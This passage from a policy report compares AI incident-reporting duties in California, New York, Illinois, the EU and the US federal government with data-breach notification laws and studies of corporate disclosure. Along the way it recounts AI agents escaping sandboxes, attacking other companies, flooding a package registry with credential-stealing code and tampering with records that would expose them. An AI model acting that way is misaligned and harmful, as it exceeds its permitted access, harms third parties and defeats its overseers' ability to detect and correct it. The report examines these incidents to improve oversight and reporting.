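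The remaining requirement is that the deception demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". LawAI's *Recommended Amendments to California’s AI Incident Reporting Provisions* calls this a judgement that a developer cannot make with confidence. A developer could reasonably argue that a break-in with modest damage is weak evidence about the risk of a billion-dollar disaster. One could also argue that the incident did demonstrate such an increase in risk, because hundreds of agents had left their sandbox and attacked another company, and some had tampered with the records that would have exposed them. The state's conclusion implies a narrow reading of the clause, and a developer deciding for itself whether to report has good reason to read it the same way.

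LawAI also notes that public data does not show whether the research prototype behind most of the attack was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If it was not, it is not a "frontier model" under SB 53, and the law would only encourage OpenAI to report what the prototype did, however much harm it caused. As training methods become more efficient, developers will be able to build equally capable models with less computation, so more of these models will fall below the threshold.

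### Proposals to change the law

On 21 August, OpenAI became the first major AI developer to call for changes to SB 53 when it asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. It defined these incidents as conduct that "could bypass a third party’s security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

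The word "could" is an improvement, because an incident would no longer have to hurt somebody before a developer had to report it. The proposed definition would have covered the attack on Hugging Face and probably the three incidents Anthropic reported in July. But it would arguably have left out the agents' takeover of DSEwiki, since anyone could edit that website and there may have been no security controls to bypass. The takeover was not yet public when OpenAI made its proposal.

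OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 the year before. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites an executive at another company who argues that stricter security requirements could also protect OpenAI's lead, because smaller competitors would struggle to pay for them. This objection is stronger against mandatory monitoring and security than against mandatory reporting, because a company that has just had a serious incident can write a report on it fairly cheaply.

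State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier and broader bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have given developers 72 hours to report certain events to the Attorney General, including a model acting autonomously other than at a user's request and a critical failure of technical controls, even if no one had been harmed. These terms fit the Hugging Face incident much better than SB 53's do. However, the event still had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of a critical harm, so OpenAI would have faced a question similar to the one in SB 53's deception clause.

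LawAI's proposal avoids that question by listing events that a developer can observe. A developer would have to report whenever a model circumvents its controls or carries out an autonomous cyberattack, or someone copies unreleased weights, even if no harm results. The duty would cover all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including unfinished ones. Developers would also have to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, since otherwise they could avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them.

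LawAI wrote its proposal in response to *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed on 18 September. The order directed the state's Government Operations Agency to advise on extending the definition of critical safety incidents to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those recently reported. The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. The governor's office summarised them in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) as including expanded incident reporting, state-set safety standards and the authority to order an emergency shutdown.

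None of this has changed SB 53's reporting rules so far. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). But California bills usually take effect the following January, so a law passed in 2027 would normally apply from January 2028. To start sooner, a bill needs an urgency clause and a two-thirds vote, as Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*.

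*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, explains that California's SB 53 is meant to give policymakers more evidence about AI risks. The law relies on companies to disclose what they know and on government bodies to check it. Singer and colleagues conclude that California still has to make sure it receives enough information on serious incidents.

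By that standard, the reporting section failed its first major test, because the evidence from the summer came from a victim, outside researchers and companies that disclosed it voluntarily.

Singer and colleagues also consider how to sort incident information one of the early choices that will shape the law for years. LawAI's definition would make that sorting a much bigger job. If even a small share of the tens of thousands of odd episodes under review in late September involved a circumvented control, Cal OES would need enough staff to find the urgent ones.

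### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, became law in December 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amendment became law in March 2026, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it was not in force during the summer's incidents.

According to Gluck's section-by-section comparison, New York's amended RAISE Act has the same definition of a critical safety incident as California's SB 53 and the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger. Developers report to New York's Department of Financial Services and have 72 hours to do so, compared with 15 days in California.

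New York also defines more clearly when the reporting period starts. The 72 hours begin when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or when it learns facts sufficient for a "reasonable belief" that one has. The second trigger keeps a developer from gaining time by leaving its assessment unfinished. The developer and the department may still disagree about when the facts were sufficient, but they can settle that from dated records.

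This makes New York's deadline better than California's, but it applies to the same small set of events because the definition is identical. The Hugging Face incident would probably have fallen outside the RAISE Act too. The Department of Financial Services may share reports with other government bodies at its discretion, and Gluck lists no duty to publish them. New York's regulators can make rules on how the law works in practice, whereas California's law leaves updating definitions to the legislature, and this difference could become important later.

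Illinois followed in mid-2026 with a law modelled on the other two. The state's emergency management agency administers the law. According to the consulting firm KPMG, its definition of critical safety incidents also includes stolen weights leading to death or injury, catastrophic risks and deceptive models. California's definition has spread to two more states, so legislators who want to cover containment failures will have to amend it in all three.

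### The European Union

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties, which are easy to confuse because both concern "serious incidents".

Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems, which include software for screening job applicants and some medical devices. Providers report to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened. They generally have 15 days to report, but only 10 for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. They may submit an incomplete report first. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk rules, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. The start date matters little for containment failures in testing, because an experimental agent in a developer's own test would not normally be a high-risk system. The law firm Freshfields points out that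 the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 does not address general-purpose models.

Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act sets the relevant duty for frontier developers. Providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, must track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", as the law firm network act legal explains in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

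The Act gives no number of days here, and its definition of a serious incident fits the case badly. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* attributes the poor fit to legislators writing the definition for AI systems with a particular purpose and not adapting it when they added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. An incident is serious if it leads directly or indirectly to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment.

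Of the kinds of harm in the AI Act's definition, LawAI considers only harm to property plausible for the Hugging Face incident. "Property" in this part of the Act seems to mean physical objects, so it may not include data. The break-in would therefore fall outside the literal European definition as well, even though the Act sets no minimum sum. In California, SB 53 counts intangible property, but its $1 billion minimum would exclude the break-in.

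The Commission has tried to close this gap with guidelines that treat "serious cybersecurity breaches" as serious incidents. Their examples include cyberattacks and a model copying out its own weights. LawAI argues that the second example shows a model can be the attacker as well as the target. This reading is sensible, but the guidelines also describe such breaches as "related to the model or its physical infrastructure", and a developer reluctant to report could take that to mean only attacks on the model. The guidelines state how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, but they do not bind the courts.

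The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign voluntarily and follow to demonstrate compliance, is much more specific. OpenAI has signed its safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025, but Article 55 still applies to Meta. A signatory must submit an initial report within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Each deadline runs from when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved. A signatory must report even if it only reasonably suspects that its model caused the harm.

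The initial report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, and the developer's response. The developer must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. The final report is due within 60 days of the resolution and must include a root-cause analysis that describes the model's outputs, the inputs behind them and any safeguards that failed, along with related patterns such as near misses. If the developer lacks any required information, it must note that in the report.

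This staged reporting resolves much of the conflict between speed and accuracy, because a company can send what it knows within five days and correct it at set times afterward. The Code also calls for most of the information that readers found missing from OpenAI's first public post, including the chain of events. But these reports go to the AI Office, and neither Article 55 nor the Code requires the developer to publish them.

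OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office, according to LawAI. Its legal duty to do so may have depended on its having released one of the models involved, because the AI Act applies to models on the EU market and it is uncertain whether it covers purely internal ones. OpenAI never intended to release the prototype that drove most of the attack, but some agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, two days before the break-in at Hugging Face began. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement brought the whole incident under the Act, and that the report therefore had to cover the prototype too. If every agent had run on the prototype, OpenAI would have had a stronger argument for not reporting the incident. One of the three models in Anthropic's July report was also internal.

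OpenAI's other conduct suggests that the duty does not yet reliably lead companies to report. In May its agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI writes that OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office and has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI suspects that legal uncertainty is at least partly responsible. Whatever OpenAI's reasons, the uncertainty gave it room to report the incident that was already in the news and leave out another.

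### The US federal government

Congress has not passed a law requiring AI developers to report incidents, and Newsom's executive order cites this inaction as a reason for California to act. General federal rules, such as those on what listed companies must tell investors, may apply to some incidents, but they were written for other purposes.

The closest thing to a federal reporting duty for AI is the White House task force's October demand for immediate disclosure. The demand lacks the force of a statute, and the task force made it before anyone had designed a process for disclosure. Its deadline is stricter than any in the state laws, but developers can't apply it without knowing which incidents to report and when the reporting period starts.

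*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, describes how the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI. KPMG warns that the administration may challenge some state laws or try to override them, and it is unclear whether states could reduce that risk by deferring to federal rules.

Under SB 53, Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as California's, and a developer can then comply with that document instead. The document need not require any report to California, so if the federal government creates a reporting process, the state could accept it and receive no incident reports itself.

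### How much reaches the public

The table compares the duties as they stand in December 2026.

| Regime | Trigger | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Required content | What the public sees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from misused weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; deception showing increased catastrophic risk | Frontier developers to Cal OES | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours for imminent danger to life, to an appropriate authority | Date, reasons it qualifies, short description, whether internal use | Anonymised annual summary from 2027 |
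| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same as California | Frontier developers to the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours for imminent danger | Same four items | No required publication of individual reports |
| EU, Article 73 | Serious incident with a high-risk AI system | Providers to national market surveillance authorities | 2, 10 or 15 days | Initial report may be incomplete | No required publication by the provider |
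| EU, Article 55 and the Code of Practice | Serious incident with a general-purpose model with systemic risk; the Commission includes serious cybersecurity breaches | Providers to the AI Office | "Without undue delay"; under the Code 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, then updates and a final report | Under the Code: harm, victims, chain of events, model, response, root cause | No required publication by the provider |
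| US federal government | No AI-specific statute; White House demand for disclosure of incidents | Developers, through a process announced in October 2026 | "Immediately" | Not set by statute | No statutory right to see reports |

None of these laws requires a developer to publish an account of a particular incident. SB 53 does require large developers to publish a framework that explains how they would identify and respond to critical safety incidents. A reader in California who looks up a company's framework still cannot find out from the state whether the company has ever had such an incident.

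Lowering the threshold for reporting would give regulators much more information, but developers could still keep their reports short and confidential. If SB 53 had covered the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI could have met its duty by sending Cal OES a confidential paragraph, and the public would have had to wait for an annual summary that named neither company.

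## What do data-breach laws require a notice to say, and by when?

California handles leaks of personal data much more openly than AI incidents. A company that loses the data of more than 500 Californians must notify each of them and send the Attorney General a sample notice. Anyone can then look up the breach in the Attorney General's online database. Breach-notification laws are a useful model for AI incident reports because legislators have had more than twenty years to rewrite the parts that failed.

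### California's standard notice

The first such law in the US was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1386* (2002). It begins with findings that the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department received 1,932 identity theft cases in 2000, more than twice as many as the year before, and that victims had to act quickly to limit the damage. The purpose of the notice was to warn victims, and the law did not require a company to explain the breach to anyone else.

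California's law originally required a business to notify a resident if it knew or reasonably believed that an unauthorised person had acquired the resident's name along with a Social Security number, a driver's licence number, or an account number and its access code. Encrypted data did not count. The business didn't have to judge whether the thief was likely to misuse the data, which made the rule easy to apply. But legislators have to keep extending the list of covered data, which now includes medical, biometric and genetic data, licence-plate records and the login details of online accounts.

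The 2002 law did not prescribe what a notice had to contain, so a company could comply with a vague letter. Later amendments added minimum contents and a requirement for plain language, and the California Legislature's *SB 570* (2015) added a standard title and headings. The current text, which the bill-tracking site GovBuddy reproduces in *SB 446* (2025), requires the title "Notice of Data Breach" and five headings. The required contents fit under them roughly like this:

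- "What Happened?" covers a general description of the breach, its date or estimated date, and whether a police investigation delayed the notice.
- "What Information Was Involved?" covers the types of personal data.
- "What We Are Doing" covers any free identity-theft protection, which must last at least 12 months if the company was the source of a breach that exposed Social Security or licence numbers.
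- "What You Can Do" covers contact details for the credit reporting agencies, if the breach exposed the same kinds of numbers.
- "For More Information" covers the company's name and contact details.

The statute includes a form that companies can fill in. Its fixed headings help readers find what they need and make evasive answers easier to spot. A company may leave out the description and the date of the breach if it can't yet determine them.

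The notice has to give the date of the breach and the date of the notice, but not the date the company discovered the breach, so a reader can't tell how long the company waited to send it. OpenAI's first post on the Hugging Face incident also left out the discovery date.

### From "without unreasonable delay" to 30 days

For more than twenty years, companies in California had to send notices "in the most expedient time possible and without unreasonable delay". This flexible standard suits different kinds of breaches, since a stolen laptop takes much less investigation than an intrusion across a large network. But it lets each company judge how much delay is reasonable. In its analysis *SB 446* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection blamed the vague wording for notices that arrived months or even years late. The campaign group Oakland Privacy told the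 committee that a defined timeline would stop businesses from delaying notices to protect their reputation or finances.

Since 1 January 2026, California has given companies 30 calendar days to notify consumers of a breach, starting from the day they discover it or someone notifies them of it. New York, Colorado and Florida also set 30 days, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq (2025). California companies have had to send the Attorney General a sample notice since 2012, according to the law firm Pillsbury's *California data breach notification requirements* (2025), but they had no deadline for sending it until the new law set one of 15 days after they notify consumers.

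A company may exceed the 30-day limit "as necessary to determine the scope of the breach" and restore its systems, and the statute puts no limit on the extra time. The 2002 law had nearly the same exception. The deadline also does not address breaches that go unnoticed. The committee complained that many companies had reported breaches more than a year after someone first accessed the data, but some of that time may have passed before the companies knew.

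Companies may also delay a notice if a law-enforcement agency determines that sending it would impede a criminal investigation, for instance by alerting the thief. Once the agency allows the notice, the company must send it promptly. The notice must disclose the delay, so a company can't easily falsely claim that an agency made this decision.

A business that stores data for someone else must tell the data's owner "immediately" after discovering a breach. Contractors often find the problem first but have no contact with the people affected. A similar duty would suit outside testing companies such as Irregular, whose faulty set-up contributed to incidents at Anthropic and Meta.

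### Reporting before the facts are complete

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, sets separate rules for telling the authorities and telling the people affected. Article 33 requires the organisation responsible for the data to report a breach to the supervisory authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. If the organisation takes longer, it must give reasons.

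The report must describe the breach, its likely consequences and the organisation's response, and name a contact. Where possible, it should also give the kinds and approximate numbers of people and records affected. Organisations may provide the information in phases, since few can establish all of it in three days. The authority can start work on an incomplete report, and the organisation can't withhold a report because its investigation is unfinished. However, Article 33 sets no dates for the later phases and does not expressly require a root cause.

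The 72 hours start when the organisation becomes "aware" of the breach. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), a body of national data-protection authorities, says in its *Guidelines 09/2022 on personal data breach notification* (2023) that an organisation is aware once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. The organisation may first investigate briefly to find out whether there was a breach, but not to work out how serious it was. The law firm Wyrick Robbins therefore warns in *5 key takeaways from the EDPB's final guidelines* that companies probably can't delay the deadline by finishing their risk assessment first.

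If an AI law started a 72-hour deadline at a similar point, the invented developer Larch would have had to file its first report by 19 March, because a colleague realised on 16 March that the agent had entered a real server. The security chief didn't find the copied client records until 20 March, so that report would have understated the harm, and Larch would have had to correct it in the next phase.

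Article 33 also exempts breaches that are "unlikely" to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. This saves authorities from having to read about every misdirected email, but an organisation that is unsure about the risk must still report. By contrast, California's SB 53 requires a developer to report a model's deception only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Under that wording, a developer that is unsure does not have to report.

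A threshold creates a problem because the organisation itself decides which breaches fall below it. The GDPR therefore requires organisations to document the facts, effects and remedial action for every personal data breach, including those they don't report, so that the authority can check whether they judged correctly. If OpenAI had needed to keep such a record of containment failures, it would have had to write down the internet access its staff noticed in May and the takeover of DSEwiki, and an inspector could have compared its reasons for not disclosing them.

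Article 34, *Communication of a personal data breach to the data subject*, also requires organisations to notify the people affected, in clear and plain language, if the breach is likely to put them at high risk. The threshold is higher than for notifying the authority because people who receive too many unnecessary warnings may start ignoring them. Article 34 sets no fixed number of hours for this notice. An organisation doesn't have to send it if encryption made the data unreadable, if later measures removed the high risk, or if contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort. In the last case, it must instead make a public announcement that informs people equally effectively. The authority can overrule an organisation that decides not to notify people.

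These rules may soon loosen. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the 72-hour deadline to 96 hours and introducing a common template for reports, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. Under the proposal, organisations would have to notify the authority only of "high risk" breaches, according to *Digital Omnibus package* by the law firm Bird & Bird. Authorities would then hear about fewer breaches, so organisations' own records would matter more.

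The proposal would also let companies file reports under several laws through a single EU portal. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting* lists six sets of rules this would affect, not including the AI Act. In October 2026, the member states agreed to replace the portal with one entry point in each country, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). They will negotiate with the European Parliament once it has settled its own position.

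### Several audiences, several stages

The US rule on health data, part of the regulations under the health privacy law HIPAA, requires notice to more audiences than the GDPR does. Hospitals, health insurers and similar organisations must notify patients without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovering a breach. If the breach affects more than 500 residents of a state, they must also tell prominent local media within the same period. If it affects 500 or more people, they must notify the Department of Health and Human Services at the same time as the patients, and the department posts the breach on a public list. They report smaller breaches to the department once a year, so it doesn't have to handle each one urgently.

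The health rule is also unusually strict about when the clock starts. A breach counts as discovered on the first day that the organisation knew of it or would have known with reasonable diligence, and what one employee knows generally counts as known to the whole organisation. Under a rule like this, Larch could not gain time by closing a valid alert as a glitch. OpenAI's statement that its leaders were unaware of the agents' message board would not have delayed the clock either, because other staff had seen the board. But people may argue afterwards about what a diligent company would have noticed. Notices to patients must include the dates of the breach and its discovery, if known, so patients can see at least part of the delay.

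The EU's NIS2 directive, which covers cybersecurity in sectors such as energy, transport and digital infrastructure, spreads reporting over three stages. All three reports go to the national cybersecurity response team or another authority:

- Within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, the organisation sends an early warning, which indicates whether it suspects a malicious or unlawful act and whether other countries could be affected.
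- Within 72 hours of becoming aware, it sends a fuller notification with an initial assessment of severity and impact and any available technical signs of the intrusion.
- Within one month of that notification, it sends a final report with a detailed description, the type of threat or likely root cause, and the measures taken. If the incident is still going on, it sends a progress report instead, and the final one follows within a month of dealing with the incident.

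Each stage of NIS2 reporting requires only what an organisation can reasonably know by then, and the final stage has a fixed deadline, unlike the GDPR's phases. An incident counts as significant if it is capable of causing severe disruption or considerable damage, so an organisation cannot wait to see whether the harm occurs. Reports are not public by default, but the authority can inform the public, or require the organisation to do so, if this would help contain the incident or is otherwise in the public interest.

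The US has been trying to set up a comparable system for critical infrastructure since 2022, when Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) recounts that the Act followed major attacks that had shown how much the government depended on companies' voluntary reports. Companies would have to report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. The Act also requires prompt updates when substantial new or different information emerges, whereas SB 53 only permits amended reports.

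None of these duties applies yet. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). The rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still pending on 10 November. Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA. Many commenters asked for a narrower scope and less overlap with other federal rules. The scope is still open, according to the security vendor Paubox in *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026).

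In November, CISA introduced a more detailed form for voluntary reports. It includes questions about whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider threat, and CISA hopes the answers will help it connect incidents that would otherwise look separate. A regulator that collected similar reports on AI incidents might have linked Anthropic's and Meta's cases through their shared contractor. But none of the four categories that Mascellino lists would distinguish an escaped AI agent from a human hacker.

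| Law | Recipient | Trigger | Clock start | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California breach law | Affected residents; Attorney General if more than 500 | Unauthorised person acquires listed types of data | Discovery or notification of the breach | 30 days; sample to Attorney General 15 days after notices |
| GDPR, Article 33 | Data-protection authority | Breach, unless unlikely to put people at risk | Awareness | 72 hours where feasible, then phases |
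| GDPR, Article 34 | Affected people | Likely high risk to them | Not specified | Without undue delay |
| US health-data rule | Patients; department; media for large breaches | Breach of unsecured health data, unless compromise is improbable | Actual discovery, or when a diligent organisation would have known | 60 days; yearly to the department for small breaches |
| NIS2 | Response team or authority | Significant incident, including potential harm | Awareness | 24 hours, 72 hours, then one month after the second report |
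| CIRCIA (not yet in force) | CISA | Qualifying cyber incident | Reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 hours after a ransom payment |

### Where containment failures differ

The California law, the GDPR and the health rule protect people whose personal data has leaked, but a containment failure may not expose any personal data. OpenAI's agents filled DSEwiki with thousands of posts but may not have taken anyone's data. The AISI agent that pressed a volunteer to accept malicious code might not have triggered a breach law even if it had succeeded. The number of people affected is also a poor measure of how severe a containment failure is, because an agent's break-in at a single company can reveal a serious weakness in a model that millions of people use.

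For containment failures, breach laws also put the duty to report on the wrong organisation. They require notice from whoever holds the data, and NIS2 and CIRCIA similarly apply to the organisation that suffers the incident. If the agents had taken personal data from Hugging Face, Hugging Face would have had to notify the people concerned, even though OpenAI's system did the damage. But OpenAI held the agents' transcripts and knew what task it had given them. A better-suited rule would need to place the main duty on the developer and still expect some information from the victim, whose logs may record effects that the transcripts don't.

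A developer reporting a containment failure has to describe what its own system did to somebody else, whereas a company reporting a hack can present itself as the victim of a crime. The developer therefore has more reason to fear lawsuits and to word its report defensively. Under NIS2, the mere act of notifying does not increase an organisation's liability. An AI law could adopt that protection while leaving the developer liable for the damage itself.

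The exception for police investigations makes less sense when the attacker is the developer's own agent, because there may be no criminal to alert. A short delay to fix a software flaw is easier to justify. California's exception for restoring "the data system" would not clearly cover such a delay, since the flaw may be in another company's product, as it was with JFrog's package server.

California's five headings would work fairly well for the accounting firm in the Larch example if the notice also listed the affected systems, the times of access and any stolen passwords. They would work badly for a public report because they leave no obvious place for the model's name, its instructions, the safeguards the developer had switched off or the signals staff missed. Readers need those details to judge whether the same thing could happen again.

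Breach laws do provide a good way to notify victims whom the developer can't identify or reach. Since 2002, California has allowed a company without enough contact details to notify victims through a prominent post on its website and statewide media, along with email where it has an address. Anthropic, for example, published its July report before it had managed to reach one of the affected organisations. In such cases, a public report with enough detail for the victims to recognise themselves may be the only notice they get.

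## Have breach-notification laws worked?

Breach-notification laws have produced a large public record of breaches and have probably reduced identity theft by a few per cent. But companies still hide some serious attacks, and the notices they do send explain less than they used to. The 2024 paper *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* calls the question of whether the laws work "far from settled".

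### Do companies report?

In the first half of 2026, US state agencies and the federal health department published 5,429 breach filings, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2026 Midyear Data Breach Report*. The Clearinghouse, a non-profit that has tracked breaches since 2005, grouped these filings into 1,969 separate breaches, because a company often files in several states. Filings fell 16% from a year earlier, and breaches fell 10%.

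Another American non-profit reports the opposite trend. The Identity Theft Resource Center's *Malicious Insiders Surge as H1 2026 Data Compromises Set Pace for Record* (2026) counts 1,803 breaches in the same six months, up from the little over 1,700 implied by its figures for the first half of 2025. After more than twenty years of mandatory notices, it is hard to say whether breaches are becoming more or less common, partly because many notices never become public. The Privacy Rights Clearinghouse found that 36 states require companies to report breaches to the attorney general or another agency, but only 21 publish what they receive.

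Even a perfect count of reports would not show how many companies comply. A new law leads companies to report breaches they would previously have kept to themselves, so the number of reported breaches can rise while the true number falls. A fall in reports could likewise mean either fewer breaches or lower compliance.

Public records can badly misstate the scale of a breach, as the biggest one of 2026 so far shows. In April, attackers broke into Canvas, a learning platform that its owner, Instructure, says more than 8,000 institutions use. Fifteen public filings in four states together confirm about 18,400 affected people. One of the filings, a listing in Wisconsin, also repeats the attackers' claim to have data on 275 million users. Instructure has not confirmed a total, but the Clearinghouse's count includes the attackers' figure, which makes up about 80% of all the people it lists as affected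 by breaches in the first half of 2026.

AI incidents could easily produce the same kind of record. Irregular's faulty test set-up contributed to break-ins by both Anthropic's and Meta's models. If each developer reports only on its own models, readers have to spot the common cause themselves.

### Which attacks companies hide

To study breaches that companies did not report, Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, looked at attacks that companies had kept quiet and outsiders later exposed. They collected 276 attacks on 156 listed US companies between 2010 and 2015 and sorted them into three groups:

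- In 143 cases, the company disclosed the attack before outsiders discovered it, or at the same time.
- In 47 cases, the company had known for at least two days and said nothing, and then an outsider discovered the attack.
- In 86 cases, the company said after the discovery that the attack had done no material damage, or it ignored the reports, which the researchers treated as the same thing.

Share prices fell by an average of 0.72% in the month after a company disclosed an attack, compared with 3.56% after an outsider exposed one that the company had kept quiet about. Both figures allow for movements in the wider market. When the company had kept quiet for at least two weeks, the average fall was 4.83%.

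The obvious explanation is that companies hide their worst attacks. Two other measures support this, though less firmly. On a severity index from 0 to 10, withheld attacks averaged 4.92 and disclosed ones 4.32. As a share of market value, the companies' own damage estimates were about three times as large for withheld attacks as for disclosed ones, but there were only 32 estimates and the difference could be due to chance.

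Investors may have been punishing the concealment as well as the attack. Amir and colleagues tried to control for this and still found that withheld attacks did more damage. They could not, however, include hidden attacks that never came to light. If outsiders find big attacks more easily than small ones, those attacks may be milder than the ones they studied.

The study also estimates how suspicious investors have to be before a manager discloses. It uses a model by the economist Ronald Dye, in which the manager knows about an attack and investors do not. If the manager says nothing, investors mark the shares down a little anyway, by the chance that the company is hiding an attack multiplied by the average damage from hidden attacks. The manager discloses only if the resulting fall would be smaller than this markdown. At the tipping point the two are equal, so:

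chance that the company is hiding an attack = largest loss worth disclosing ÷ average loss from hidden attacks

The average loss after disclosure was 0.72%. If disclosed losses are spread evenly between zero and the tipping point, the tipping point is twice the average, or 1.44%. Dividing that by 3.56% gives 40%, so managers tend to disclose an attack once investors think there is a 40% chance that one has happened.

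This figure is rough because it assumes an even spread and because the 0.72% fall was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The underlying point, that a company gains more from silence when nobody suspects anything, is more secure. Consistent with this, the companies that withheld attacks had fewer financial analysts following them (about 10 on average, compared with 14 for those that disclosed) and had reported more weaknesses in their financial controls.

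The wording of the law also seems to affect managers' behaviour. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) studied whether managers traded their company's shares before an attack became public. Managers were less likely to do so where state law clearly required them to report the attack than where they could use their own discretion. This is a reason to worry about tests that rely on the developer's own judgement, like the one for deception in California's SB 53.

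Disclosure laws may also have side effects. Obaydin, Xu and Zurbruegg (2024), in *The unintended cost of data breach notification laws*, found that share prices became more likely to crash after states introduced these laws. Managers who expected investors to overreact to a forced breach disclosure appear to have held back other bad news, which then came out all at once.

### When silence pays

Laube and Böhme (2015), in *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities*, ask what happens when a company has to report to a regulator that can audit it and fine it. Reporting has a price, which they call disclosure costs: the paperwork, plus the lost business and reputation if the news gets out. Silence costs nothing unless an audit finds the breach. In simplified form, a company that cares only about money stays silent if:

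disclosure costs > chance that an audit finds the unreported breach × penalty

Suppose reporting its break-in would cost Larch, the invented AI developer, $5 million in lost contracts. If there is a 5% chance an audit would find the incident, the penalty has to exceed $100 million for reporting to be cheaper. If the chance is 50%, a penalty of just over $10 million is enough.

Very large penalties could deter concealment with fewer audits, but they would also fall on honest companies that are poor at detecting breaches, because an auditor who finds an unreported breach can't tell whether the company hid it or never noticed it. In a companion paper, *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities*, Laube and Böhme (2015) predict that these companies may respond by spending too much on detecting breaches and too little on preventing them.

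In return, the regulator can use the reports to warn other companies about an attack that is spreading. But Laube and Böhme conclude that, even under optimistic assumptions about how much these warnings help, it may be difficult to set penalties at a level where the law benefits society overall. This prediction comes from a model that uses no data on real companies.

The objection about honest ignorance is weaker for AI developers. The victim of a human hacker may have few traces of the break-in, but a developer whose own agent breaks out normally has the transcript, and its alert system records who looked at which warning. For example, an auditor reading OpenAI's records of the 27 June alert would have known that the company had noticed something. Auditors can check this only if developers have to keep such records and let auditors see them.

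### What the notices leave out

Only 24% of US breach notices in the first half of 2026 gave any details of how the attack happened, the lowest share the Identity Theft Resource Center has ever recorded. The share was about 31% a year earlier, according to the center's *H1 2025 Data Breach Analysis* (2025).

The Privacy Rights Clearinghouse gives a less alarming figure. It could not determine the cause of 33.8% of breaches from the public record, up from 22.6% in 2022. The two organisations' figures probably differ because they define "cause" differently. The Clearinghouse sorts breaches into broad types such as "hacking" or "accidental disclosure", and a notice can reveal the type without explaining how the attacker got in.

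State agencies are responsible for some of the decline because they increasingly publish a summary table without the company's letter. The letter is now public for 62% of breaches, down from 70%. Companies are also writing less informative letters. Even among breaches where the full letter is public, the share with no identifiable cause has more than doubled since 2022. California's standard form would not prevent this, because its "What Happened?" section requires only a general description.

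Readers also struggle with what the letters do contain. In *You ‘Might’ Be Affected*, Zou, Danino and colleagues (2019) analysed 161 notices that companies had sent to consumers, nearly all of them letters, from the files of Maryland's attorney general. The typical notice required the reading ability of a US tenth-grader, aged about 15 or 16, and the hardest needed a university education. Many companies played down or obscured the chance that the reader was affected.

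*How to write an effective data breach notification?*, a trade-press summary of a study of breach notices, reports that companies used words such as "potentially" and "may" and stated that they had found no evidence of misuse. They usually explained how readers could protect themselves, but buried the advice in long paragraphs and rarely said which steps were urgent.

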